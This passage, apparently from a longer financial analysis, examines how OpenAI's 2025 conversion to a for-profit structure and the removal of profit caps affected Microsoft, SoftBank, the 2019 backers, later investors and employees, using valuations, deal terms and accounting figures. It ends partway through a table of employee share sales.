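Much of the bargaining was about what OpenAI was worth. Morgan Stanley, working for Microsoft, estimated $122 billion to $177 billion. Goldman Sachs, working for OpenAI, put it at $353 billion.

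Each bank's estimate of OpenAI's value favored its own client. Microsoft was exchanging a claim with a maximum dollar value for a percentage of the company, so a lower valuation meant a larger share. If Microsoft's claim counted as the full $92 billion, it came to 26 percent of OpenAI at Goldman's estimate and between 52 and 75 percent at the lower estimate from Morgan Stanley, Microsoft's bank.

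At Morgan Stanley's values, however, Microsoft's claim was probably worth less than its full $92 billion, because a company worth $122 billion to $177 billion was unlikely to pay off $275 billion of capped claims. If the holders shared profits in proportion to their targets, Microsoft's third would have been worth about $41 billion to $59 billion, even before allowing for uncertainty.

On 11 September 2025, the two companies signed a memorandum that gave Microsoft a 32.5 percent stake. That stake would be worth $92 billion if the company were valued at $283 billion, which is between the two banks' estimates and closer to Goldman's. The percentage is also close to Microsoft's 33.5 percent share of all the target redemption amounts. GeekWire gives no reason for the number, and either match could be chance. But if the negotiators started from Microsoft's share of the capped claims, they let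 it keep nearly the same percentage and removed the cap, roughly as happened to the investor in Harbor, the imaginary company, who kept 10 percent.

If Microsoft instead had a claim on 49 percent of profits, as The Decoder reports, it gave up about a third of its percentage. The two figures may describe different stages of the payments. According to Sacra, Microsoft would take most of the profits in the near term, which would fit a high percentage early on and a lower one over the whole $275 billion.

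By closing, new investors' money had diluted Microsoft's stake from 32.5 percent to 27 percent, and OpenAI's valuation had reached $500 billion. At that valuation, a $92 billion claim would have given Microsoft 18.4 percent. The remaining 8.6 percent of the company is worth the same $43 billion as before. The veto doesn't explain all of that difference, because a percentage agreed in September was bound to look generous once buyers valued the company well above either bank's estimate.

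### Cloud spending, model rights and the revenue share

The October 2025 deal covered more than the shares, and the two companies changed several of the other terms again in April 2026. OpenAI described the first version of the deal on the day of the conversion. OpenAI (2026) announced the second version, and Benzinga summarized most of its terms.

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
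| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032, but no longer exclusive |
| Cloud computing | OpenAI buys another $250 billion of Azure services; Microsoft loses its right of first refusal | OpenAI may offer its products on any cloud, but usually launches them on Azure first |
| OpenAI's revenue share to Microsoft | Continues until an expert panel verifies AGI, with payments spread over a longer time | Same percentage through 2030, up to a fixed total |
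| Microsoft's revenue share to OpenAI | Not mentioned | Ends |

The change to the model rights, like the lifting of the cap, let Microsoft gain more if OpenAI succeeded on the largest scale. Under the earlier terms, GeekWire reports, OpenAI's board could have cut Microsoft off from future models by declaring that the company had reached AGI. (Musk's lawyer said at the trial that Microsoft had access to AGI from 2023, but OpenAI's October 2025 announcement says the rights "now" include such models.) Microsoft's profits from OpenAI would also have stopped at the cap. The deal removed the cap and postponed the possible loss of new models until 2032.

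The $250 billion Azure commitment is the biggest number in the deal, but it is revenue, and Microsoft must pay to build and run data centers out of it. Microsoft's whole cloud business kept 66 percent of revenue after direct costs in the year to June 2026, according to its *Form 10-K* (2026), which would be $165 billion on $250 billion. The margin on AI computing is probably thinner, since Microsoft attributes the fall in its overall cloud margin to AI infrastructure. OpenAI would also have bought a good deal of computing from Microsoft anyway, so only part of the commitment is a benefit of the deal.

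*Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the three months to September 2026, about 11 percent of Microsoft's total. Wetter testified that Microsoft had recognized about $9.5 billion from the partnership in total through March 2025. At the September quarter's pace, Microsoft would take in $92 billion within two and a half years. Hood's 2019 prediction that the cloud would matter more than the capped return looks right, at least for revenue.

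According to audited accounts seen by Zitron and reported in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, OpenAI's expenses to Microsoft were $17.2 billion in 2025, against total revenue of $13.07 billion. New investors were in effect paying a large part of the Azure bill. Their investment diluted Microsoft's stake in OpenAI, but much of the cash went to Microsoft as a supplier. The $250 billion Azure commitment therefore depends on OpenAI's ability to keep raising money.

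Six days after the conversion, OpenAI signed a seven-year, $38 billion contract with Amazon's cloud division. Before it lost its right of first refusal, Microsoft could have claimed such work for itself, so its gain on the Azure commitment needs to be weighed against business it can no longer keep from rivals.

The revenue share is separate from Microsoft's capped claims. OpenAI pays it out of sales, whether or not the company makes a profit. *OpenAI's trillion-dollar question* (Mawson, 2026) puts the share at a fifth of sales. On 2025 revenue, that would be about $2.6 billion. The revenue share existed before the conversion and continued after it, so it is not part of the gain from lifting the cap.

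In April 2026 the companies capped these payments. The Information, citing a person with knowledge of the arrangement, reported that the cap was $38 billion. Reuters could not immediately verify the figure (*OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue sharing at $38 billion*, 2026), which matches the Amazon contract only by coincidence. If Microsoft's share is 20%, the payments will reach the cap once OpenAI has earned $190 billion in revenue subject to sharing.

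Business Chief's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn* puts OpenAI's estimated savings from the cap at $97 billion through 2030, which implies that Microsoft would otherwise have received about $135 billion. To owe that much, OpenAI would need about $675 billion of revenue in a few years, up from $13 billion in 2025. The estimate is therefore best read as what Microsoft gave up if OpenAI grows as fast as it hopes.

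Even then, Microsoft doesn't lose the whole $97 billion. The money stays in OpenAI, and Microsoft owns nearly a quarter of the company, so about $22 billion before tax comes back to it through the value of its shares. The rest benefits the other shareholders, including the Foundation. Microsoft also saves what it would have kept paying OpenAI under its own revenue share, but none of these reports gives that amount.

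In April, Microsoft traded away a possible $97 billion of revenue, six months after it won shares with no cap on their returns. That concession matters when estimating what Microsoft makes from OpenAI as a whole, but it shouldn't be subtracted from the October gain, because the two deals were made at different times and Microsoft got other things in return for the concession.

### What Microsoft's accounts record

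Microsoft has recorded almost none of this as profit. In the year to June 2026, it recorded net gains of $6.5 billion ($5.0 billion after tax) from its OpenAI investments, mainly the dilution gain from the conversion. In the previous two years it recorded losses, mainly its share of OpenAI's losses.

| Period | Effect of OpenAI investments on Microsoft's net income |
|---|---|
| Year to June 2024 | $1.1 billion loss |
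| Year to June 2025 | $3.6 billion loss |
| July to September 2025 | $3.1 billion loss |
| October to December 2025 | $7.6 billion gain |
| January to June 2026 | About $0.5 billion gain |
| July to September 2026 | $0.2 billion gain |

The figure for the quarter of the conversion comes from an earnings release by Microsoft (2026), and both July to September figures come from Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026). The January to June 2026 figure is the annual total minus the two earlier quarters.

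Microsoft's accounts are a poor guide to the value of its OpenAI stake. They show a net gain of about $0.4 billion over more than three years. In that time, Microsoft exchanged claims worth at most $92 billion, plus increases, for shares now worth about $286 billion at the latest price. At the end of June 2026, its balance sheet valued all its equity-method investments at $12.0 billion, though buyers valued its OpenAI shares alone at many times that. The earlier losses also don't show that the investment was going badly.

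Zitron found a $41.55 billion loss for 2025 in OpenAI's accounts from changes in the value of "convertible interests" and a warrant liability, and linked it to the conversion. The loss has no evident connection to the $43 billion by which Microsoft's shares exceeded its old ceiling, though the amounts are close. It reflects a rise in the value of certain claims on OpenAI, whatever caused the rise, and Zitron does not identify who held them.

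### Nadella's defense

Nadella told the jury in May 2026 that the investments "worked out well because we took the risk", Bloomberg Law reported. He said nobody else had been willing to fund OpenAI and called the decision a "one-way door". Microsoft could not afford to build one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI, so its own AI teams went without scarce computing power, according to GeekWire. He also said Microsoft had spent heavily on infrastructure beyond the $13 billion.

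Microsoft's investment in OpenAI carried real risk. In 2017 Microsoft's cloud executives rejected a large computing deal with OpenAI as too expensive. When the two companies discussed a bigger partnership in early 2018, the head of Microsoft's AI research recalled seeing no sign of an imminent breakthrough on a visit to the laboratory. Nadella had a defensive motive for investing. In April 2022 he wrote that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become 'the next IBM'* takes this as evidence that he invested to survive. That fear didn't reduce the risk, though an investor who felt it might have accepted a lower financial return.

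The cap already included payment for risk. Microsoft and OpenAI knew in 2019 that the money might be lost, and they agreed to cap the return at 20 times the investment. By 2021 the cap on new investment was 6 times, presumably because the investment looked safer. If Nadella is right that Microsoft deserved a large reward for backing an unproven laboratory, that justifies a return of up to $92 billion, plus the agreed increases. It doesn't justify a higher return, because removing the cap in 2025 didn't increase the risk Microsoft had taken in 2019.

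A rough calculation shows how much risk the original terms compensated for. An investor who will either lose everything or collect 20 times the money breaks even if the chance of success is 1 in 20. At a multiple of 6, the chance has to be 1 in 6. The maximum return on all $13 billion was about 7 times the money, which required a chance of 1 in 7. The shares were worth about 10 times the investment at their October 2025 price and 22 times at the latest price, enough to compensate for odds of 1 in 10 and 1 in 22. Microsoft was willing to invest on terms that required better odds than those, though it also expected to profit from the cloud business and the license. The calculation leaves out the wait for the money, which would raise the odds needed in every case.

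Most of the money also went in after the riskiest period. Microsoft committed $10 billion of the $13 billion when ChatGPT was already a hit, though it deserves some credit for starting negotiations before the launch. Microsoft also got something in return for its spending beyond the $13 billion. It gained access to OpenAI's technology for its own products, and OpenAI's bill for 2025 alone was larger than Microsoft's total investment commitment.

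Schizer questioned whether even the $92 billion was reasonable. Microsoft's target was about 15 times the nonprofit's, and he asked whether its contribution had been that much more important. The comparison overstates the imbalance because it leaves out the nonprofit's residual claim, which was by far its most valuable asset if OpenAI succeeded. His objection to the annual increase in Microsoft's ceiling is stronger, because each increase put more money ahead of that claim without requiring anything further from Microsoft.

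Luciano-Adams reports that Nadella also suggested Microsoft, as an early and foundational investor, might have expected a larger stake if OpenAI had become an ordinary company instead of a public benefit corporation. That may be true, but Microsoft's gain should be measured against the contracts it had signed before the conversion, which limited its return.

A better argument for the extra return is based on what Microsoft gave up in 2025. It gave up a profit cap that would have kept rising by 20 percent a year, and a claim that would have paid more than its shares if OpenAI did only moderately well. It also let OpenAI buy computing elsewhere. Those concessions were worth something to OpenAI and the Foundation, possibly tens of billions of dollars. But Microsoft set their price while it could still block the conversion, and the risks it took in 2019 are irrelevant to whether that price was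 fair.

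## SoftBank, the first backers and other investors

How much OpenAI's other investors gained when the caps were lifted depends mainly on when they invested. The 2019 backers' returns were capped at 100 times their investment, so the cap would have limited them only if OpenAI became enormously successful. SoftBank and others who invested in 2024 and 2025 wrote the expected conversion into their contracts. Amazon and Nvidia invested on a large scale only after the conversion, and bought shares that never had a cap.

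### The backers of 2019

Vinod Khosla's venture capital firm, Khosla Ventures, and the charitable foundation of LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman each invested $50 million. The University of Michigan invested $20 million. A fund of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator and a trust of Gmail creator Paul Buchheit also invested. If the first round came to about $176 million without Microsoft, as the 85 percent in OpenAI's 2019 memo implies, the Y Combinator fund, Buchheit's trust and any smaller investors together supplied about $56 million.

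Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘He wanted to be CEO’*, reports that Khosla invested in OpenAI at a $1 billion valuation, putting in twice as much as in any other initial investment he had made in 40 years. He sent his fund's investors a letter apologizing for how foolhardy the investment looked.

The cap of 100 times the original investment limited Khosla Ventures' return to $5 billion and the University of Michigan's to $2 billion. A court exhibit also lists $2 billion as Michigan's target redemption amount. The exhibit puts Michigan and other early investors ahead of Microsoft in any payout, according to Particle News' *Court Filing Shows Michigan’s Early $20 Million OpenAI Bet Targeted $2 Billion* (2026), which supports Sacra's account of who would be paid first.

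Several news outlets mistook the $2 billion ceiling on Michigan's return for a valuation. The Next Web wrote that the stake "is now worth two billion dollars". The EDU Ledger treated the figure as the amount the university expects to get back, though it added that the real return might be higher. The ceiling no longer applies, so the stake's value depends on what buyers will pay for the shares.

It is unclear how close these backers came to making 100 times their money, because OpenAI hasn't published their percentages and the unofficial figures differ widely. Fortune (2023), citing The Information, said Khosla Ventures took a 5 percent stake in 2019. The table of owners that circulated in April 2026 values Khosla's holding at about $1.5 billion, or 30 times its investment, according to the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. That is 0.18 percent of an $852 billion company, so for both figures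 to be right, the stake would have had to shrink by a factor of 28.

A third estimate comes from the old caps. Staff and first-round investors had caps totaling about $177 billion, which is Schizer's $275 billion minus the shares of Microsoft and the nonprofit. OpenAI reported that staff and other investors held 47 percent of the company. If buyers in the latest rounds took 17 points of that, staff and first-round investors received roughly 30 percent. If OpenAI divided that 30 percent in proportion to the caps, Khosla Ventures would have received about 0.85 percent, or 0.73 percent after the share sale of March 2026.

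| Basis for Khosla Ventures' share in March 2026 | Share | Value at $852 billion | Multiple of money invested | Company value at which the shares reach $5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circulated table of owners | 0.18% | $1.5 billion | 30 | $2.8 trillion |
| Proportional to the old caps | 0.73% | $6.2 billion | About 120 | $690 billion |
| 2019 stake, with no dilution at all | 5% | $43 billion | About 850 | $100 billion |

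The last row is only an upper limit, since later investors and staff certainly diluted the stake. The first row looks too low. On Schizer's figures, OpenAI would have paid every capped claim in full once its payouts reached $275 billion, including $5 billion to Khosla Ventures. A 0.2% share of the same $275 billion is about half a billion dollars, and it's hard to see why an investor near the front of the line for payouts would have accepted that exchange. Fortune also described the stake as worth billions in 2023, when OpenAI was a much smaller company. Khosla Ventures may have sold part of its holding since then, which would explain some of the gap.

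If the middle row is about right, the first backers' caps would have begun to matter somewhere between the October 2025 and March 2026 prices. But these investors also gave up favorable terms. Khosla Ventures, with 0.85 percent of the shares, does better than under the old terms only if OpenAI eventually pays out more than about $590 billion. If the payout is between $275 billion and $590 billion, Khosla receives less than it would have before the conversion.

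The circulated table is even less reliable on Hoffman. *The $852B Cap Table Mess* (2026), a web page that presents the table, lists him and the investor Peter Thiel as 2015 "angel investors" with a return of 140 times on about $10 million. People who gave money to OpenAI in 2015 were donating to a nonprofit and got no stake in return. According to the same page, OpenAI had no investors or equity at that time.

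Hoffman's foundation and the University of Michigan, which supplied about 40 percent of the first-round money, are charitable or public bodies. Whatever they gained goes to charity or education, though not to OpenAI's mission. Their gains are a small part of the whole, because their combined profit caps were $7 billion out of $275 billion.

### SoftBank's terms

SoftBank, the Japanese investment group led by Masayoshi Son, first invested five years later, on very different terms. It had invested $2.2 billion by March 2025, when it agreed to lead a round of up to $40 billion, with $10 billion to come from co-investors. The round valued OpenAI at $260 billion before the new money.

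OpenAI had no ordinary shares to sell to SoftBank. According to SoftBank Group's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025), it instead bought "Convertible Interest Rights", which were claims on the old for-profit arm that would turn into preferred shares of a new company after a conversion. The preferred shares were to carry a liquidation preference equal to the money invested, so if the company was bought or shut down, holders could take their money back before ordinary shareholders received anything. If the company listed on a stock market, the preferred shares would become ordinary shares.

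OpenAI says all its holders now own the same type of stock, but these terms seem to conflict with that. SoftBank also described the shares it bought in 2026 as preferred. If the liquidation preference survived the conversion, a simpler version of the old payment order will remain in force until OpenAI lists its shares.

The 2025 round came in two payments. The first, of $10 billion, was due in April whatever happened. The second would be up to $30 billion if OpenAI completed "a recapitalization of its economic waterfall" by the end of the year, or in some circumstances early 2026, and only $10 billion if it didn't. In finance, a waterfall is the order in which a company pays its holders, so the condition covered both the profit caps and the order of payment.

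Half of the $40 billion depended on the conversion, including $12.5 billion of SoftBank's own money. SoftBank paid $7.5 billion in April and $22.5 billion in December, and co-investors supplied the rest. Without the conversion, SoftBank's second payment would have been $10 billion. eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control* (2025) gives a slightly smaller difference, reporting that SoftBank could have cut its own contribution from $30 billion to $20 billion.

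Three days before the conversion, Reuters' *SoftBank approves remaining $22.5 billion of OpenAI investment, the Information reports* (2025) cited a report that SoftBank's board had approved the second payment on condition that the restructuring was completed. The money arrived on 26 December. According to SoftBank Group's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025), SoftBank then held about 11 percent of OpenAI, and co-investors had put in $11 billion, slightly more than planned.

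| SoftBank's purchases | Amount | OpenAI's value before the new money |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 to March 2025 | $2.2 billion | Several prices |
| April 2025 | $7.5 billion | $260 billion |
| December 2025 | $22.5 billion | $260 billion |
| Other purchases by February 2026 | About $2.4 billion | Not given |
| April, July and October 2026 | $30 billion | $730 billion |
| Total | $64.6 billion | |

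SoftBank said in February 2026 that it had invested $34.6 billion in OpenAI, $2.4 billion more than the payments it had announced. Only the roughly $10 billion to $12 billion it paid before 28 October 2025 went into OpenAI's old structure. The December payment bought shares that no longer had a profit cap, although SoftBank had agreed the price nine months earlier.

### The $26.6 billion that investors could reclaim

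Reports from 2025 often said that investors could take back $26.6 billion, plus interest, if OpenAI failed to restructure in time. Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*, written in May 2025, says that investors in the last two funding rounds had this right.

The figure seems to combine two sums. The October 2024 round was $6.6 billion, and its investors reportedly had a right to repayment with 9 percent interest. The other $20 billion matches the amount by which the SoftBank round would have shrunk, which SoftBank's announcement describes as money the investors would not have to pay. They couldn't have reclaimed $20 billion in May 2025 anyway, since only $10 billion of the round was due by then.

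OpenAI faced a bill of about $7.8 billion, including two years' interest, and stood to lose $20 billion it was counting on. This was a serious threat to a company with an operating loss of $20.9 billion in 2025. It held about $25 billion in cash at the end of that year, according to the accounts Zitron obtained, and SoftBank had paid in $22.5 billion only days before.

The investors seem to have cared more about removing the caps than about ending the nonprofit's control. According to Obsolete, they could reportedly get their money back if OpenAI did not end that control. In May 2025, under scrutiny from the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control and that everyone would get ordinary stock. Obsolete predicted that the investors would waive repayment in return for the end of the caps, and that is roughly what happened. SoftBank,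 whose written condition had concerned the waterfall and didn't mention control, paid in full. Some investors may have thought that the nonprofit's control meant little after its board fired Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days.

Altman gave a different reason for dropping the caps. In a letter that Obsolete quotes, he wrote that the capped structure made sense when one company might dominate AGI but not in a world with many strong competitors. Obsolete argued that if OpenAI no longer expected trillion-dollar profits, the caps would be irrelevant and investors wouldn't have pushed to remove them.

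That reply is persuasive about the caps. Even a cap of 6 times their investment, like Microsoft's in 2023, would not have limited the 2025 investors' returns until OpenAI was worth about $1.8 trillion. But the payment order gave them another reason to object. Their place in that order isn't known, but if they were paid only after the $275 billion of older claims, they needed a large success just to get their money back.

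### Was the cap ever in the price?

The Information reported that the old structure would have kept Thrive Capital and SoftBank from major gains. Both had bought in expecting a conversion, though, and a buyer who expects a cap to disappear will pay more than one who expects it to stay, so those gains can't be credited entirely to the conversion.

Let *U* be the value of an investor's stake without a cap, *K* its value if the conversion fails, and *p* the chance that the conversion happens. A fair price for the stake, ignoring any discount for risk, is

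*P* = *pU* + (1 − *p*)*K*

If the stake would be worth $10 billion without the cap and $6 billion with it, and the conversion has an 80 percent chance of happening, the fair price is $9.2 billion. The investor then gains $0.8 billion when the conversion goes through. The formula used for Microsoft would give a gain of $4 billion, because it compares the value of the shares with the value of the capped claim. The investor had already paid for the other $3.2 billion in the purchase price. That amount benefited OpenAI, and therefore those who already held claims on it, because OpenAI could raise the same sum by selling a smaller share of the company.

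A right to repayment has an even stronger effect. If the investor can get the purchase price back when the conversion fails, then *K* equals *P*, and the equation becomes

*P* = *pU* + (1 − *p*)*P*

The equation's only solution is *P* = *U*, for any nonzero chance of conversion. An investor with a reliable refund should pay the full price of an uncapped share, because if the conversion fails they lose only time, and here the 9 percent interest compensated them for that. On that reasoning, the October 2024 investors paid the uncapped price, so removing the cap gave them almost nothing they hadn't already paid for.

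Part of SoftBank's position was less protected. If the conversion had failed, SoftBank could have withheld $12.5 billion, but the $7.5 billion it had paid in April would have stayed in the old structure, and another $10 billion would have followed. That exposure should have lowered the price somewhat, but it can't have lowered it much. Older claims were due to take the first $275 billion, so a $260 billion valuation makes little sense unless one expects those claims to go away.

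### SoftBank's gains

SoftBank carries its OpenAI stake at market value and reports changes in that value as profit or loss, so its accounts are much more useful here than Microsoft's.

| Period | Gain on OpenAI |
|---|---|
| To September 2025 | About $15.6 billion |
| October to December 2025 | $4.2 billion |
| January to March 2026 | About $25.2 billion |
| Total at 31 March 2026 | $45.0 billion |

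The gain for the last quarter of 2025 comes from Invezz (2026). The Edge Singapore reported a total gain of $19.8 billion at the end of that December. Three months later, according to Envalith's summary, SoftBank had invested $34.6 billion and valued its stake at $79.6 billion. The other two rows are calculated by subtraction. SoftBank Group's *Financial Report 2026* (2026) gives a total gain of $41.5 billion for its Vision Funds in the year to March 2026, and the gain on OpenAI was about as large.

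SoftBank had recorded more than a third of the $45 billion before the conversion. It reported a gain of 2,156.7 billion yen from April to September 2025, according to Jiji Press' *SoftBank Group Posts Record 2.9-T.-Yen Profit* (2025). The gain for April to December was 2,796.5 billion yen (Adnkronos, 2026), so 77 percent of that gain came in the first six months. SoftBank had paid in only about $10 billion by then. It presumably also counted the value of its agreement to invest another $22.5 billion at the March price.

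That agreement gained SoftBank about $15 billion. The $260 billion valuation plus the $41 billion raised put OpenAI's value at $301 billion. By the time of the conversion, buyers valued the company at $500 billion, two thirds more, so SoftBank's $22.5 billion had bought shares worth about $37 billion. The gain came out of everyone else's percentage of the company.

It seems mostly fair to call SoftBank's gain a reward for committing early, because it had to pay the March price even if OpenAI's value fell, provided the conversion went ahead. The gain came mainly from OpenAI's growth, but the conversion probably contributed. Some of the rise in OpenAI's value from $301 billion to $500 billion must reflect buyers' growing confidence that they would get ordinary shares. Nobody can say how much, because ChatGPT's revenue was growing quickly in the same months.

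The January to March gain comes from the next funding round, which valued OpenAI at $730 billion before new money. An 11% stake at that valuation is worth $80 billion, almost exactly the value SoftBank reported, and 2.3 times what SoftBank had paid. A cap at any higher multiple would not yet have limited SoftBank, but removing it would still have been worth something to SoftBank because OpenAI might become much more valuable later.

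The circulated table gives a different gain. MEXC's *OpenAI’s Cap Table Is Out* (2026) says SoftBank had committed $64.6 billion, owned a stake worth $99.3 billion and was up by more than $50 billion. But the stake was worth only $34.7 billion more than the commitment, which included $20 billion that SoftBank had not yet paid in April 2026. Subtracting only the $44.6 billion it had paid gives a gain of $54.7 billion, which may be the source of the claim. *The $852B Cap Table Mess* instead uses a cost of "$50B+", which also gives a gain of about $50 billion. SoftBank's own figure of $45 billion at the end of March is better.

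SoftBank has since paid the rest in three equal installments, the last on 1 October 2026, and holds about 13 percent of OpenAI, according to 每经网's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026). At the $1.25 trillion valuation, that stake would be worth around $160 billion, about $95 billion more than it cost. This gain is on paper, at a price OpenAI had difficulty getting from new buyers. SoftBank also relied on borrowed money, and sold bonds to pay the October installment.

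### Thrive and the buyers of 2023

Thrive Capital, Joshua Kushner's venture firm, invested over several years. The circulated table lists its stake as 1.98 percent of OpenAI, bought for $3.5 billion and worth $16.9 billion in March 2026. As with SoftBank, part of the gain comes from a favorable price. Thrive invested about $1 billion in December 2025 at a valuation of $285 billion, according to Catenaa's *Thrive Capital Bets $1 Billion on OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI was worth $500 billion at the time, so Thrive received shares worth about $1.75 billion. It may have held an earlier right to buy at the lower valuation.

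Thrive's earliest investment is more relevant to the caps. In April 2023, Thrive led a purchase of about $300 million of OpenAI shares with Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia Capital and Khosla Ventures, at a valuation of $27 billion to $29 billion. There is no sign that these buyers had a right to repayment or a promise of conversion, and their caps aren't public. If their returns were capped at six times their investment, as Microsoft had accepted three months earlier, they could have collected at most $1.8 billion, unless the cap rose each year. By March 2026, their shares were probably worth 15 to 20 times the purchase price, or $4.5 billion to $6 billion.

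If so, lifting the caps gave the 2023 buyers about $9 to $14 for each dollar they had invested. Leaving out annual increases, the same subtraction gives about $8 for Microsoft. For Khosla Ventures' 2019 investment, it gives a little over $20 if the middle estimate of its share is right, and nothing if the circulated table is right. The 2023 buyers' total gain is much smaller than Microsoft's. The October 2024 investors paid a higher price, and at the latest valuation their shares are worth a little under 6 times what they paid.

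### The $41.55 billion charge

*OpenAI's leaked financials reveal soaring losses as it prepares to go public* (Tolomia, 2026) describes OpenAI's $41.55 billion loss on convertible interests and a warrant as a charge related to the conversion. The charge could easily be read as the price of the conversion, or as the amount OpenAI gave its investors.

According to Vested Finance, accounting rules treated the convertible interests as liabilities, roughly as if OpenAI owed their holders money. OpenAI had to revalue them every quarter, and whenever its valuation rose it recorded the increase as a loss.

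For example, the imaginary company Harbor takes $10 billion from an investor in exchange for a right to shares that it will issue later. Harbor's value then rises by 60 percent, so the right is worth $16 billion. Harbor must record a $6 billion loss even though it hasn't paid anyone. When it issues the shares, the $16 billion liability becomes part of its equity.

A rough calculation suggests that ordinary growth in OpenAI's valuation can explain nearly the whole charge. The October 2024 investors put in $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. The price of their claims rose by about two thirds by March 2025, when OpenAI was worth $260 billion before new money, and by another two thirds by October, so their stake gained about $11.6 billion in value. The $41 billion of the 2025 round gained about $27 billion. Together these gains come to about $39 billion, close to the $41.55 billion charge.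 The calculation assumes that no other new shares diluted these investors, and that OpenAI treated the money promised for December like the money it already had.

As OpenAI's valuation rose, OpenAI booked a loss on what it owed SoftBank, and SoftBank booked part of the same change in value as a gain.

The charge shows value passing to investors in the sense that holders of these claims ended the year with far more than they had paid, mostly because they had fixed their price before OpenAI's valuation rose. But it measures the change in value of the same claims during 2025, not the gain from lifting the cap. The charge could have been nearly as large if OpenAI had never had caps and had sold convertible rights to ordinary shares instead.

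The $41.55 billion charge also seems to leave out Microsoft, the 2019 backers and the staff, the holders whose caps are best documented. They held older kinds of claims, which don't appear to have been convertible interests. The OpenAI Foundation received a warrant in the conversion. If that is the warrant in the accounts, part of the charge is value that went to the charity rather than to investors.

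The $41.55 billion revaluation charge was non-cash. Without it, OpenAI's 2025 loss would have been $18.8 billion instead of $60.35 billion, before OpenAI assigned part of the loss to other owners. Cape Fear Advisors, in *OpenAI, adding it up*, also treats the charge as non-cash and separates it from the $21.8 billion of losses assigned to other owners.

### Investors after the conversion

Amazon committed $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each, in the round that closed in March 2026. They might not have invested so much under the old terms, but they paid full price for uncapped shares, so the change of structure gave them no gain on this money.

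Their gains since then have come from growth in OpenAI's share price, which rose by about 45 percent between March and November 2026. Shares worth $50 billion at the March price would now be worth about $72 billion. SoftBank did slightly better than a buyer paying the market price each time, because the terms in SoftBank Group's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) had set the share price for all three of its payments back in February. The $10 billion it paid in October bought shares worth about $14.5 billion at the price new investors paid a month later.

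Nvidia is the only investor shown with a loss in the circulated table. Particle News' *Leaked OpenAI Cap Table Shows Microsoft’s 17x Gain* says its 3.47 percent stake was "slightly underwater" because much of its contribution came as credits for computer chips. A simpler explanation is that the percentage is slightly wrong. Nvidia's $30 billion is 3.52 percent of the $852 billion valuation, which matches the figure in *The $852B Cap Table Mess*. At that percentage, the loss nearly disappears.

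## Employees and former employees

Current and former staff held more than half of all the capped claims, with a ceiling of $150 billion for the whole pool. The conversion's effect on any one of them is harder to determine, because OpenAI has not published how many shares it gave for each profit participation unit (PPU) or what each employee's cap was.

### From units to stock

The conversion turned PPUs into common stock. Newer grants are often restricted stock units (RSUs), promises of shares once certain conditions are met, according to *A Thoughtful Approach to Liquidity at OpenAI* (2026), a guide for the company's staff by the wealth adviser Aspiriant. Anyone whose first grant came after the conversion never had a cap, so they gained nothing from its removal.

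Field, in *OpenAI is finally letting employees donate their equity to charity*, reported that staff sold units for about $430 each in October 2025, and that a share had a fair market value of about $483 after the conversion. These prices are the closest thing to a public exchange ratio. Field's source believed the price had risen partly because OpenAI now owed its nonprofit less in possible future profits.

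If one unit became one share, holders gained 12 percent within weeks, or about $9 billion on the $80 billion of stock that staff reportedly held. This would be the gain not already included in the price buyers paid in October. The estimate is shaky because the ratio is a guess, an appraised value can differ from a sale price, and some of the rise may reflect the company's growth after early September, when OpenAI presented the October offer to staff.

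The old units also have a tax advantage. Aspiriant says that people who sell them typically pay capital gains tax, while RSUs may be taxed as ordinary income at a sale or listing. The top federal rates are 20 percent on long-term gains and 37 percent on ordinary income, before surtaxes. Mercer Advisors' *OpenAI Employee Stock Compensation Planning* mentions "double-trigger" RSUs, which usually means that staff receive the shares only after working for a set time and after the company has listed or been sold.

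New staff no longer have to wait for their first shares. OpenAI cut how long employees must work before their equity vests from twelve months to six in April 2025, and told staff in December that it was dropping the requirement, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said the change would encourage new employees to take risks.

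### How much of the company staff hold

Estimates of the staff's share run from about 19 percent to 26 percent, but the higher figure includes shares that nobody had yet received. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly sets aside $50 billion for employee stock program*, OpenAI set aside a stock pool in the fall of 2025 worth $50 billion, or about 10 percent of the company, on top of $80 billion already issued to staff. At a $500 billion valuation, the issued stock is 16 percent of the company, and the pool brings the total to 26 percent. The Decoder writes that employees "now own" the 26 percent, but BTW Media explains that the pool is for awards to current and future employees.

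Shopifreaks' *OpenAI completes its restructuring into a for-profit Big Tech goliath* (2025) also lists staff as holding 26 percent at closing and other investors 20 percent. A newsletter is weak evidence, but the total of 46 percent is close to the 47 percent that OpenAI published for both groups, so OpenAI's figure probably included the employee pool.

Since then, new investors have diluted both measures. The table assumes that staff sold nothing and that OpenAI added nothing to the pool.

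| What counts as the staff's share | October 2025 | March 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock already issued by the conversion | 16%, $80 billion | 13.7%, $117 billion | 13.5%, $169 billion |
| The same, plus the whole new pool | 26%, $130 billion | 22.3%, $190 billion | 22.0%, $275 billion |

An estimate of 19 percent in 2026 would fit a count that included roughly 60 percent of the pool, so it doesn't necessarily mean that staff lost anything except through dilution.

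The first row is the better estimate of the gain from lifting the cap, because the new pool did not replace any capped claim. It may be a little low. BTW Media describes the $80 billion as vested equity, and if that is right, units that staff had not yet earned would add to the total.

### Turning shares into cash

Staff could not sell on a stock exchange, so they turned most of their gains into cash through tender offers, organized sales to buyers OpenAI had approved.

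| Sale | Company value | Amount sold | Limit per person | Buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | About $27 billion | Not known | Not known | Outside investors |
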